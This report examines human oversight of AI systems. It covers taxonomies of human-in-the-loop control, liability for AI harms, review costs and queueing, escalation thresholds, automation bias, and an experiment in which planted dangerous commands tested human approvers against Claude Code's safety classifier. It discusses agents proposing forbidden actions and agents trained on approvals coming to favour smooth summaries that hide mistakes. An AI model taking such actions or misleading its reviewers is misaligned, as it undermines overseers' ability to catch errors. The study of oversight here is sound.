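# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI systems: what it costs in efficiency and how it changes legal accountability

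## What a human in the loop is, and who can be held to account

In a human-in-the-loop set-up, a person takes part in an automated decision before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist confirms or overrules a tool that has flagged bleeding on a head scan, or a bank employee reads a credit score and then decides on the loan. In a human-on-the-loop set-up, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene, as a safety driver does in a self-driving test car. In a human-out-of-the-loop set-up, the system runs and no one is in a position to intervene. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses these terms for systems in operation, so they don't cover people who label data or rate answers while a developer trains a model.

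Legislators and companies use human oversight as a safeguard. The EU AI Act, for example, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. Because the activity is deliberate, an organisation has to assign someone to it, train them and give them time for it. Intervening can mean correcting one output, halting the process or sending the whole system back for retraining. The person needs enough understanding to notice a problem and enough control to act on it.

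### How much the person can change

The loop vocabulary describes when a person can act, but not how much they can change. To measure that, Chiodo and colleagues built a stricter scale from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute. Their model is the oracle machine, a program that runs by itself but pauses at certain points to send a question to an outside source (the "oracle"), then continues with whatever answer comes back. In their version, the oracle is a human. They do not assume that the person is right, or even consistent from one day to the next, and the model specifies only where the person's answers enter the process.

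The scale depends on what Chiodo and colleagues call a real query. A question put to the person is real if different answers send the program down different paths that can lead to different results. A dialogue box fails this test if all its buttons lead to the same result. A stop button also fails. It lets the person halt the machine when it consults them, but a halt produces no output, and Chiodo and colleagues do not count it as a possible result.

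Whether a question is real can also depend on the questions around it. If a program has to guess the sum of two unknown whole numbers, *m* and *k*, learning whether *m* is even reveals nothing about the sum by itself. If the program then learns whether *k* is even, it can work out whether the sum is even. The question about *k* would be useless without the question about *m*.

Chiodo and colleagues sort human-in-the-loop set-ups by the number of real queries and illustrate the categories with a route planner and the driver of a car.

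A route planner is an example of **trivial monitoring**. The driver enters a start and a destination, the planner shows one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it.

In **endpoint action**, the human makes one choice, at the end. For example, a route planner lists several routes, with labels such as "fastest" or "most fuel-efficient", and the route the driver picks is the result.

In **involved interaction**, the human and the system have several exchanges, with no limit fixed in advance. For example, a driver types "I want to visit my sibling". The planner prompts the driver for the day of travel, then the latest arrival time, the luggage and any companions. It computes between answers, so each reply affects the next question. The outcome may be a driving route, or a suggestion to take the train, wait until the sibling's birthday or stay at home because of the weather.

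The number of questions is a poor guide. Twenty yes-or-no questions fixed beforehand are mathematically equivalent to one choice from a list of 2<sup>20</sup> routes, a little over a million. But no driver could read that list, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that human limits matter as much as the formal structure does.

An approval gate, a very common safeguard that stops the system until a person says yes or no, can rank lower on their scale than its usual name suggests. Companies commonly call it human in the loop, which is correct by the ordinary definition because the person acts before anything takes effect. But if a "no" only stops the process, the person has no influence on the content of the decision, and the gate is trivial monitoring, like the single route that the driver can take or leave. By the definition of a real query, the classification depends on what a "no" does. For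 example, a loan officer whose "no" turns a refusal into a loan has chosen between two outcomes, which is endpoint action, whereas an officer whose "no" only leaves the file unprocessed is doing trivial monitoring.

Stopping the machine can still be very valuable, and Chiodo and colleagues call it a crucial safety role. Requiring a person's approval before an irreversible payment may prevent a disaster, even if that person never improves an ordinary decision.

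A set-up can also work less well in practice than it was designed to. For example, a bank employee may be free to decide but in fact approve every applicant above a certain score and refuse everyone below it. A line of code could do the same, so the process has been reduced to trivial monitoring. This is token review, in which a person formally approves the result but has no real influence on it. Outsiders will find it hard to spot. It is easy to show that a person is present, but showing that the system always sends that person a real query and then uses the answer requires closely analysing the whole process.

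### Collaborative and autonomous agents

An AI agent is software built around one or more AI models. It carries out a request by taking actions such as browsing the web, running code or writing files. A collaborative agent plans and works with a person, who makes choices throughout the task. An autonomous agent carries out the task without asking a person for approval at each step.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy is a design decision rather than an automatic result of greater capability. They illustrate this with an imaginary agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same while the user's role varies. The request is always for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The right-hand column below is an inference from the two sets of definitions.

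| User's role | What the user does in the example | Set-up on the scale of Chiodo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and runs the research, while the agent suggests searches and completes code | Involved interaction |
| Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, keeps the data analysis, can take over the agent's work at any time | Involved interaction |
| Consultant | Comments on the plan and the findings, which the agent then revises | Involved interaction |
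| Approver | Supplies passwords and signs off on actions chosen beforehand | Mostly trivial monitoring, with an occasional real query |
| Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off | Trivial monitoring |

Users who act as collaborators or consultants work with a collaborative agent, while approvers and observers have an autonomous one. The approver's agent still needs the user's approval at a few risky points. Feng and colleagues worry that a user who has had nothing to do for an hour may approve the next request without much care, and they leave open how designers should prevent that.

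Scales of this kind are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five roles to sort agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. An agent's risk depends on its tools as well as its autonomy. An agent that can use only a calculator may run unattended all day and do little damage, while one with many powerful tools could do more even if it stops for advice at every step.

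Since developers can set the user's role separately from the model, one product can switch between the two architectures. A coding tool may require approval before every command in one mode and run unattended overnight in another. After an accident, investigators could not tell from the product's name how much control a person had, so they would need to know which settings were in force at the time.

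### The people involved, and the kinds of liability

Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital tool that highlights suspected bleeding on head scans. The provider is the organisation that developed the tool or put it on the market. The deployer is the hospital, which uses the tool in its work. The overseer is the person who reviews, approves or monitors the tool's output, such as a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses. The person affected is the patient. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the overseer from the clinicians who use the tool to treat patients, although a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is arguably doing both jobs at once.

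An AI system cannot be a defendant. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues (July 2026), sets out how existing English law applies to AI harm that nobody intended. They wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos and supported by the Ministry of Justice. The statement is non-binding, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, but courts have followed the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptocurrency, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), a notice from the barristers' chambers of one of the drafters. The statement starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality, according to the summary in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Responsibility therefore has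 to fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use them. Contracts will mostly decide how businesses in the supply chain divide losses, but a patient or loan applicant often has no contract with the developer and needs another route.

The main basis for liability is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused foreseeable harm. Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the statement, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. On this account, the developer of a general-purpose model is mostly not liable, at least for uses it could not foresee. A professional such as a doctor can be negligent for relying on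 an AI output without checking it properly, and also for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have.

Under strict liability, a manufacturer has to pay if its defective product injures someone, however careful it was. In the UK, Whittaker explains, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 currently covers AI inside physical goods such as robots but probably does not cover pure software. The Law Commission plans to review this limit. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers AI and other software, as the legal blog Inside Privacy reports. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program could then have a strict liability claim in Dublin but not in London.

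Vicarious liability is an employer's liability for wrongs that its employees commit in their work. Nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person, but an employer can be liable for an employee who misuses one. It therefore matters legally whether a human reviews the system's output. If a radiologist carelessly approves a scan result with an obvious error, the injured patient can sue the hospital for the radiologist's mistake. If no one reviewed the scan, the patient needs other grounds, such as the hospital's own carelessness in choosing or supervising the tool. Whittaker adds that an NHS trust cannot escape its duty to patients by blaming a third-party developer, which narrows the difference between the two cases. But where nobody was at fault and strict liability does not apply, the victim bears the loss.

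The EU has no common rules specific to AI for claims based on fault. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have created some, but it was withdrawn. Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

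All of this liability arises after someone has suffered harm, but data protection law and the AI Act require companies to build certain safeguards into a system before putting it to use. A regulator can act on a missing safeguard before anyone has been hurt.

### Three meanings of accountability

Accountability is a common reason for wanting a human in the loop, but the word covers several demands. It can mean that somebody can be named as having made or approved the decision, that somebody must explain it, or, often, that somebody is liable for the harm it causes.

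Suppose a lender's system rejects an applicant and an employee clicks to confirm. The lender can identify the employee from its log, but if the employee saw only a score, they cannot explain the refusal any better than the applicant can. If the refusal was unlawful and caused a loss, the applicant will normally pursue the lender, which has the money. Strict liability further separates the duty to pay from individual fault, because a manufacturer may have to pay even when nobody can identify an individual who did anything wrong.

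The demands can also conflict. More human involvement tends to make a decision easier to explain but harder to attribute to one person, a trade-off that Chiodo and colleagues consider unavoidable. Explanation also matters for compensation, because a claimant usually has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Freshfields notes that an opaque system can make this hard to establish. Naming a responsible person is the easiest of the three demands to meet, but also the one most easily met badly. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

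Whether the law should require a reviewer therefore depends on whether review links the decision to someone who could really have changed it, whether that person can give reasons that the system's own records would not supply, and whether review makes an injured person more likely to receive compensation. It also depends on how many working hours review takes, how long it delays decisions, and how many correct decisions reviewers overturn.

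## What human review costs, and when it pays

Human review reduces efficiency in three main ways. The reviewer spends paid time on each case, the people who need the decision get it later, and the AI system may have to stop work until the reviewer answers.

The reviewer's time is the easiest cost to estimate, since it is minutes per case multiplied by the reviewer's pay. AI output can change how reviewers spend that time. For the survey *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 software reviewers ranked eight review activities by how much time each took, once for human-written code and once for AI-written code. Running the code or otherwise trying it out rose from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written code to 4.91 for AI-written code, where rank 1 takes the most time. Writing feedback fell by 0.81 places. Rankings can't show whether reviewers spent more time in total, but they suggest that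 reviewers of AI code put relatively more effort into checking whether it works and less into writing feedback.

The harm from delay depends on the decision. Waiting a day for someone to review a routine code change may do almost no harm, but the same wait for a head scan with suspected bleeding could kill the patient.

Idle time matters most for AI agents. If an agent requests approval at six in the evening and the reviewer returns at nine the next morning, the task waits fifteen hours for a decision that may take ten seconds. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists approval steps without a time limit as a common mistake, because agents can stall indefinitely. It recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. Some coding tools, such as Claude Code in auto mode, avoid most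 of these waits by letting an automated check approve routine actions. A company can also run other agents in the meantime, but they will soon send requests to the same reviewer.

### The break-even rule

A review pays for itself when:

error probability × catch rate × loss > cost of the review

The left side is the average loss that the review prevents. Suppose a payment prepared by an AI system has a 2% chance of being wrong, the reviewer catches half of all wrong payments, and each wrong payment costs the company €10,000. The review is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × €10,000 = €100. If the reviewer costs €48 an hour, that covers about two hours of their time. If a wrong payment costs only €100, the review is worth €1, which covers 75 seconds.

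All of these numbers are hard to know. The error probability differs from case to case. The catch rate depends on the reviewer's workload and the tool's design. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that tools built to give quick answers can make people worse at spotting errors later. An average loss can hide rare disasters. If one error in a thousand costs €1 million, that alone adds €1,000 to the average.

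The cost on the right side should include pay, delay, idle time and the harm reviewers do when they overturn correct decisions. That harm can be large when errors are rare. If 1% of 100,000 decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 20% of those, they correct 200 errors. If they also overturn 0.2% of the 99,000 correct decisions, they introduce 198 errors, about as many as they remove.

The value of review to a company also depends on whose losses it counts. A lender that wrongly refuses a reliable applicant loses its profit on one loan, but the applicant may lose a house. A lender that counts only its own loss will pay for less review than the applicant would want. Liability narrows this gap by making the company pay for more of the harm it causes, which makes review worth more to it. Some courts similarly compare costs with expected harm when they decide whether a precaution was reasonable.

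The rule counts only the errors that reviewers catch, but a review can have other benefits, such as giving the applicant someone who can explain a refusal. Where a law requires review, the company has to pay for it even if it costs more than it saves.

### Why queues grow sharply near full load

Delay does not rise in proportion to the number of cases. In the simplest queue model, one reviewer takes cases in order of arrival. The cases arrive at random moments and some take longer than others, again at random. The average time a case spends in the system, from arrival to decision, is then

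1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

where the service rate is the number of cases the reviewer can finish in an hour. For a reviewer who can finish 12 cases an hour, the formula gives these results:

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time per case | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 3 |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 11 |
| 11.5 | 96% | 120 minutes | 23 |

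The review itself takes five minutes on average in every row, and the rest of the time is waiting. Going from 9 to 11.5 arrivals an hour gives the reviewer 28% more work but makes the average case take six times as long, because the reviewer can't save idle time for busy periods and, near full load, has little idle time to clear a backlog. At 12 arrivals an hour, the average backlog grows without limit.

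An agent that needs several approvals waits in this queue each time. Ten approvals take a total of 3 hours and 20 minutes at 9 arrivals an hour, and 20 hours at 11.5. The reviewer spends 50 minutes on the task in both cases.

If the company hired a second reviewer to share the queue, the average time at 11.5 arrivals an hour would drop from 120 minutes to about 6.5. But each reviewer would be busy less than half the time, and the company would pay for the idle time too. Large teams that share one queue can run closer to full load, but they still need some slack. A review that costs €4 in working time costs €5.33 if reviewers are busy for only 75% of their paid hours.

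Sending reviewers fewer cases also reduces the time each case takes. Cutting arrivals by 22%, from 11.5 to 9 an hour, reduces that time by 83%.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents this kind of overload at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are merged into the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer. By April 2026, the volume of changes was 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

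After the goal was in place, AI-written changes took about 20% longer, adjusted for size, to get from the first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments from people but did not go through more rounds of review. He and colleagues conclude that the delay arose because changes were waiting for a fixed supply of human attention, not because authors were redoing bad work. This is a correlation, and the AI-written changes may have been harder in ways the data do not capture. The 20% excludes any wait before the first review. From the first saved piece of work to the merge, AI-written changes took 22% longer.

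The company kept up mainly by having people review less. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The queue formula doesn't account for this response because it assumes that reviewers always work at the same rate. Reviewers can shorten a queue by looking less closely, and overload may then lead to missed errors instead of delay. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign of extra bug fixes soon after AI-written changes. They caution that these measures are coarse and miss many defects.

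### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A company's AI system makes 100,000 decisions a month, and 1% of them are wrong. Each error costs €500. A review takes five minutes and costs €4.

In this example, reviewers who check every decision catch 20% of the errors. The company can instead rank the decisions by risk and have people check only the riskiest 10%, which contain 60% of the errors. Suppose reviewers then catch 50% of the errors they see, because they have far fewer cases and about one in 17 is wrong instead of one in 100. They would then catch 30% of all errors.

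| | No review | Review everything | Review the riskiest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 0 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Staff hours a month | 0 | 8,333 | 833 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| Cost of reviews | €0 | €400,000 | €40,000 |
| Loss from remaining errors | €500,000 | €400,000 | €350,000 |
| **Total cost** | **€500,000** | **€800,000** | **€390,000** |

At 160 hours a month each, full review takes about 52 full-time staff and selective review about five.

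Reviewing every decision costs more than reviewing none. Each review costs €4 but prevents an average of only €1 in losses, because 1% of decisions are wrong, reviewers catch 20% of those errors, and each error costs €500. Among the riskiest 10% of decisions, 6% are wrong, so a review prevents an average of €15 in losses if reviewers catch half the errors. Among the other 90%, only 0.44% are wrong, so a review would prevent about €1.11 even at that higher catch rate.

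Higher stakes and better reviewers change the result:

| Loss per error | Catch rate, full review | Catch rate, selective review | No review | Review everything | Review the riskiest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | 50% | 50% | €500,000 | €650,000 | €390,000 |
| €2,000 | 20% | 50% | €2,000,000 | €2,000,000 | €1,440,000 |
| €1,800 | 50% | 50% | €1,800,000 | €1,300,000 | €1,300,000 |
| €5,000 | 50% | 50% | €5,000,000 | €2,900,000 | €3,540,000 |

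If full review catches 20% of errors, it is cheaper than no review once an error costs more than €2,000. But selective review is cheaper still, however much an error costs, because it costs less to run and catches more errors. Full review must catch more than 30% of all errors before it can become the cheapest option at higher stakes. If reviewers catch 50% of the errors in the cases they review under both policies, full review is cheapest once an error costs more than €1,800. Reviewing every case therefore makes sense only when the stakes are high and reviewers are attentive, and a heavy caseload tends to reduce attention.

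Selective review depends on how well the company can rank its decisions by risk. If the "riskiest" 10% held only 10% of the errors, no better than a random pick, selective review would cost €515,000 and the company would do better with no review. In the original example, selective review breaks even when the selected group holds 16% of the errors. The example's 60% is plausible. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same numbers to illustrate Meta's risk score for code changes, which can flag 10% of the changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents.

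### Choosing which cases to review

The simplest way to choose cases for review is to set a confidence threshold. The system scores its confidence in each decision, acts alone above the threshold, and passes the rest to a person, which is called escalation. The break-even rule shows where to set the threshold. In the worked example, a €4 review that catches half of all errors pays for itself whenever the chance of an error is above 1.6%.

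In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested thresholds for a coding agent that asks a person before taking risky actions. Turan set a penalty of 1 for interrupting a person over a safe action, 5 for allowing an action that needed approval, and 50 for allowing an action the agent should never take. If an action is either safe or forbidden, asking carries a penalty of 1 in both cases, so the agent should ask whenever the chance that the action is forbidden exceeds 1 in 50.

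Turan then used fixed rules and a language model to score 125 actions for risk. Many were deliberately hard to judge, such as harmless commands that looked alarming and harmful ones in disguise. No threshold separated the safe actions from the dangerous ones well. To catch every dangerous action, the agent had to ask about practically every safe one too. With the penalty set at 50, the best policy was to ask about almost everything, though a lower penalty would have allowed more automation. The set is also small, and Turan alone supplied the reference labels. But the difficulty is general, since a threshold saves work only if the scores separate good decisions from bad ones.

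Thresholds fail worst when the system is confidently wrong, because the high score exempts the error from review. In the worked example, 400 of the 1,000 errors are among the decisions that nobody reviews, so even perfect reviewers would not catch them. Confident errors can also come in groups, because a system that has learned something false about one type of applicant may confidently make the same mistake about all of them.

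*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* provides some evidence from mammography. The newer version of a commercial AI model gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Some interval cancers grow quickly and may not have been visible at screening, so the model did not necessarily miss all the rest. Still, if a clinic had sent radiologists only the images with the top score, they would have seen fewer than half of the interval cancers. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers, so the upgrade improved recognition only of cancers that screening had found anyway.

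With risk tiers, the organisation sorts actions in advance by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo them, so the level of oversight doesn't depend on the system's confidence. Under the AWS guidance, an agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions by itself, notifies an operator of medium-risk actions while going ahead with them, and waits for approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. For example, it would need approval to delete a database even if it had high confidence in a wrong decision to do so.

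Tiers can miss a harmful action because they sort actions by type. Sending an email is normally low-risk, but not if the customer list is attached. Many small steps can also add up to a large one, such as a series of payments that each stay just below the approval limit. People may disagree about where the lines between tiers should be. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer rated 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Human reviewers might differ more or less than that.

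In a random audit, people check a sample of decisions regardless of score or tier. This is the only one of these methods that gives every confident error a known chance of reaching a person, but it is an expensive way to catch errors. Suppose the company in the worked example audits 1% of the 90,000 decisions it would otherwise leave alone. The 900 reviews cost €3,600. The sample will contain about four errors, and the reviewers will catch two of them, saving €1,000.

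Audits are more useful for measurement. If the company expected four errors and the auditors find 30, the risk scores are badly off and the company should lower its threshold. Audits can take place after the decision, so they need not delay anyone. But a sample of 900 gives only a rough estimate. If four errors are expected, finding anywhere from one to eight would be unsurprising. Auditors also miss some errors, so the true rate is probably higher than the one they report. Audits also don't protect against rare disasters, because the sample will almost certainly miss them.

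Learning to defer means training a system to decide which cases go to a person. A threshold uses only the machine's chance of error. A deferral system also estimates the person's chance of error, and sends them a case when their expected loss plus the cost of review is lower than the machine's expected loss. Suppose the machine has a 10% chance of error on each of two loan applications. A loan officer would have a 2% chance of error on the first, which depends on an unusual employment history, and a 15% chance on the second, which depends on a subtle pattern in thousands of transactions. A threshold would treat both applications the same way, but a deferral system would send the officer only the first.

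Most research on learning to defer assumes that the human expert stays equally good all day, according to Turan's summary of the field. Two newer methods that Turan cites are FALCON, which models how experts tire, and DeCCaF, which accounts for how many cases each expert can handle and how serious different errors are. Turan simulated a reviewer who was perfectly reliable for the first 25 cases and then got steadily worse. The fewest dangerous actions got past both the agent's own check and the reviewer when the agent escalated 64% of its actions. At that rate, 42% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when it escalated everything. The simulation shows that the best escalation rate is below 100% if reviewers decline this way, but it doesn't test whether real reviewers do.

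To train a deferral system, a developer needs to know how people decided similar cases and what the right answers were, and many organisations lack that data. A lender, for example, never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The training can also go out of date when reviewers leave or applicants change. A deferral system that learned from the same data as the model it checks may be just as overconfident on unfamiliar cases, so it gives little protection against the model's confident errors there.

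Large organisations combine these methods. Meta's system for code changes, which Adams and colleagues describe, first excludes certain sensitive code, such as code subject to financial reporting rules. It then uses the risk score to filter the remaining changes. Changes from AI tools with a good safety record can qualify if they fall in the safest 50%, and changes from other AI tools only if they fall in the safest 20%. A language model then reads the change and must classify all of it as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. An AI-written change that passes every step goes into the product after a delay in which a person can still reject it. The person is then monitoring the process ("on the loop") instead of approving each change ("in the loop"). All other changes go to a human reviewer.

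When Adams and colleagues wrote, the system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower for changes that went through the system than for changes that people reviewed. (They also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%.) Changes that went through the system caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Most of that gap could be due to Meta choosing low-risk changes for the system. The comparison suggests that Meta can identify changes that rarely cause trouble, but not that automated review is safer than human review of the same changes.

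### Measured savings in breast screening

MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening, avoided this problem by assigning cases at random. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The researchers tested whether AI could identify which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to either AI-supported reading or standard double reading without AI.

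In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The program also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the risk score while they read, but they had instructions to switch on the marks only after they had finished looking at the image themselves.

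*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result, the rate of interval cancers over two years. The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

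| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The number of meetings at which two radiologists discussed a difficult case was nearly the same (2,023 against 1,958), so the work saved on readings did not shift to those meetings.

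The main test was the rate of interval cancers, because extra detection at screening would be less reassuring if more cancers turned up afterwards. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and the result met that standard, with a ratio of 0.88 between the two rates (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The count of missed cancers was lower, as the university's announcement says, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The evidence is firmer that screening caught a larger share of all the cancers, 80.5% with AI support against 73.8% without. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

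Most examinations in the trial lost their second reader, but with either method at least one radiologist read every mammogram and could overrule the program, which radiologists often did. The program flagged the riskiest 1.2% of examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them, so about 400 women were not called back. Hernström and colleagues credit these decisions with keeping false alarms low. The trial is therefore good evidence for using AI to decide how much human attention a case gets, but it did not test removing human review entirely.

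The study also can't separate the effect of choosing which images got a second reader from the effect of the marks on the images, because the AI group had both. It tested only one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a Swedish programme that recalls few women by international standards. The researchers counted readings but didn't measure time or money. Whether the method saves money depends partly on the price of the software, and Hernström and colleagues left that question to a separate economic analysis.

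## How many errors reviewers catch

The worked example assumed that reviewers catch 20% or 50% of a system's errors. Measured catch rates vary even more. In the experiment behind Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands from a coding agent. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023), clinicians correctly diagnosed knee injuries from scans in about 67% of the cases that the AI got wrong.

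A catch rate means little without the rate of false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 99% of decisions are right, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Researchers can measure a catch rate only if they know which decisions are wrong, so they plant errors or use cases with a confirmed answer. Some tasks have no confirmed answer. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, and their judgments of which actions were risky agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance level). The majority judgment matched the reference labels for 74% of the actions.

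### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Green (2022) explains in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people follow wrong advice and also fail to act because no alarm went off. A radiologist who clears a scan because the tool marked nothing has made the second kind of mistake. In a mammography experiment, wrong AI suggestions seriously impaired the accuracy of radiologists at every level of expertise, according to the Radiological Society of North America's report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

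Part of the effect comes from anchoring, since people who see an answer before forming their own view tend to agree with it. A loan officer who opens a file marked "refuse" starts from the refusal and looks for reasons to change it, rather than judging the application independently.

Attention also falls when errors are rare. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who checks 12 an hour encounters a wrong one about once every eight hours, and approving is correct the rest of the time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this to research on two modes of thinking, one fast and habitual, the other slow and deliberate. Routine decisions favour the fast mode, and people don't easily switch to the slow one mid-task.

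Reviewers often lack context too. A permission prompt from a coding agent shows one command, but the command's risk may depend on the twenty steps before it and on which files it will touch. Agents produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues add that the person approving an agent's steps is usually also its user, who is trying to get something else done.

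Finally, people lose skills they stop using. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less practice its operator has for the moment when it fails. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After AI became routine in their work, the detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study only compared rates before and after, so something other than lost skill may have caused the drop.

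Mitchell and colleagues conclude that overseeing AI makes people worse overseers. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries over ones that help people find mistakes. Much of their evidence on agents comes from developers' own accounts and early studies. Sánchez is more cautious, and says that studies don't yet establish how much skill doctors lose or how long the loss lasts.

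Reviewers can also trust AI too little, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found when professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the prediction and their own reading as independent pieces of evidence, although both partly reflect the same image. Showing them the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore make some of them perform worse.

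### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing an AI system must meet four conditions to reduce risk.

**Causal power** means the person can change something that matters. A stop button that doesn't work gives them no causal power, and neither does a comment field that nobody reads.

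**Epistemic access** means that the person recognises the risk and knows which action would avert it, though they don't need perfect knowledge.

**Self-control** means that the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Even a conscientious overseer lacks self-control in this sense if watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

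**Fitting intentions** means the person wants to reduce the risk. A loan officer whose bonus depends on how many files they close may not want to find problems in them.

On this account, someone is morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. An organisation therefore can't make an overseer responsible by putting their name on a form. If the loan officer sees only a score, they lack epistemic access, and giving them more authority to overrule the score won't change that.

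The conditions are useful for finding faults in a set-up before anyone has measured its performance, but they don't predict what share of errors a reviewer will catch. Most of them are matters of degree, and a fairly attentive, fairly knowledgeable reviewer may catch 80% of errors or 10%.

### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can ask the user to approve each command. In auto mode, a classifier (an AI model that sorts commands into acceptable and dangerous) decides instead. Anthropic published a comparison of the two methods in August 2026.

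A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

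Testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the numbers that only one of them caught, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
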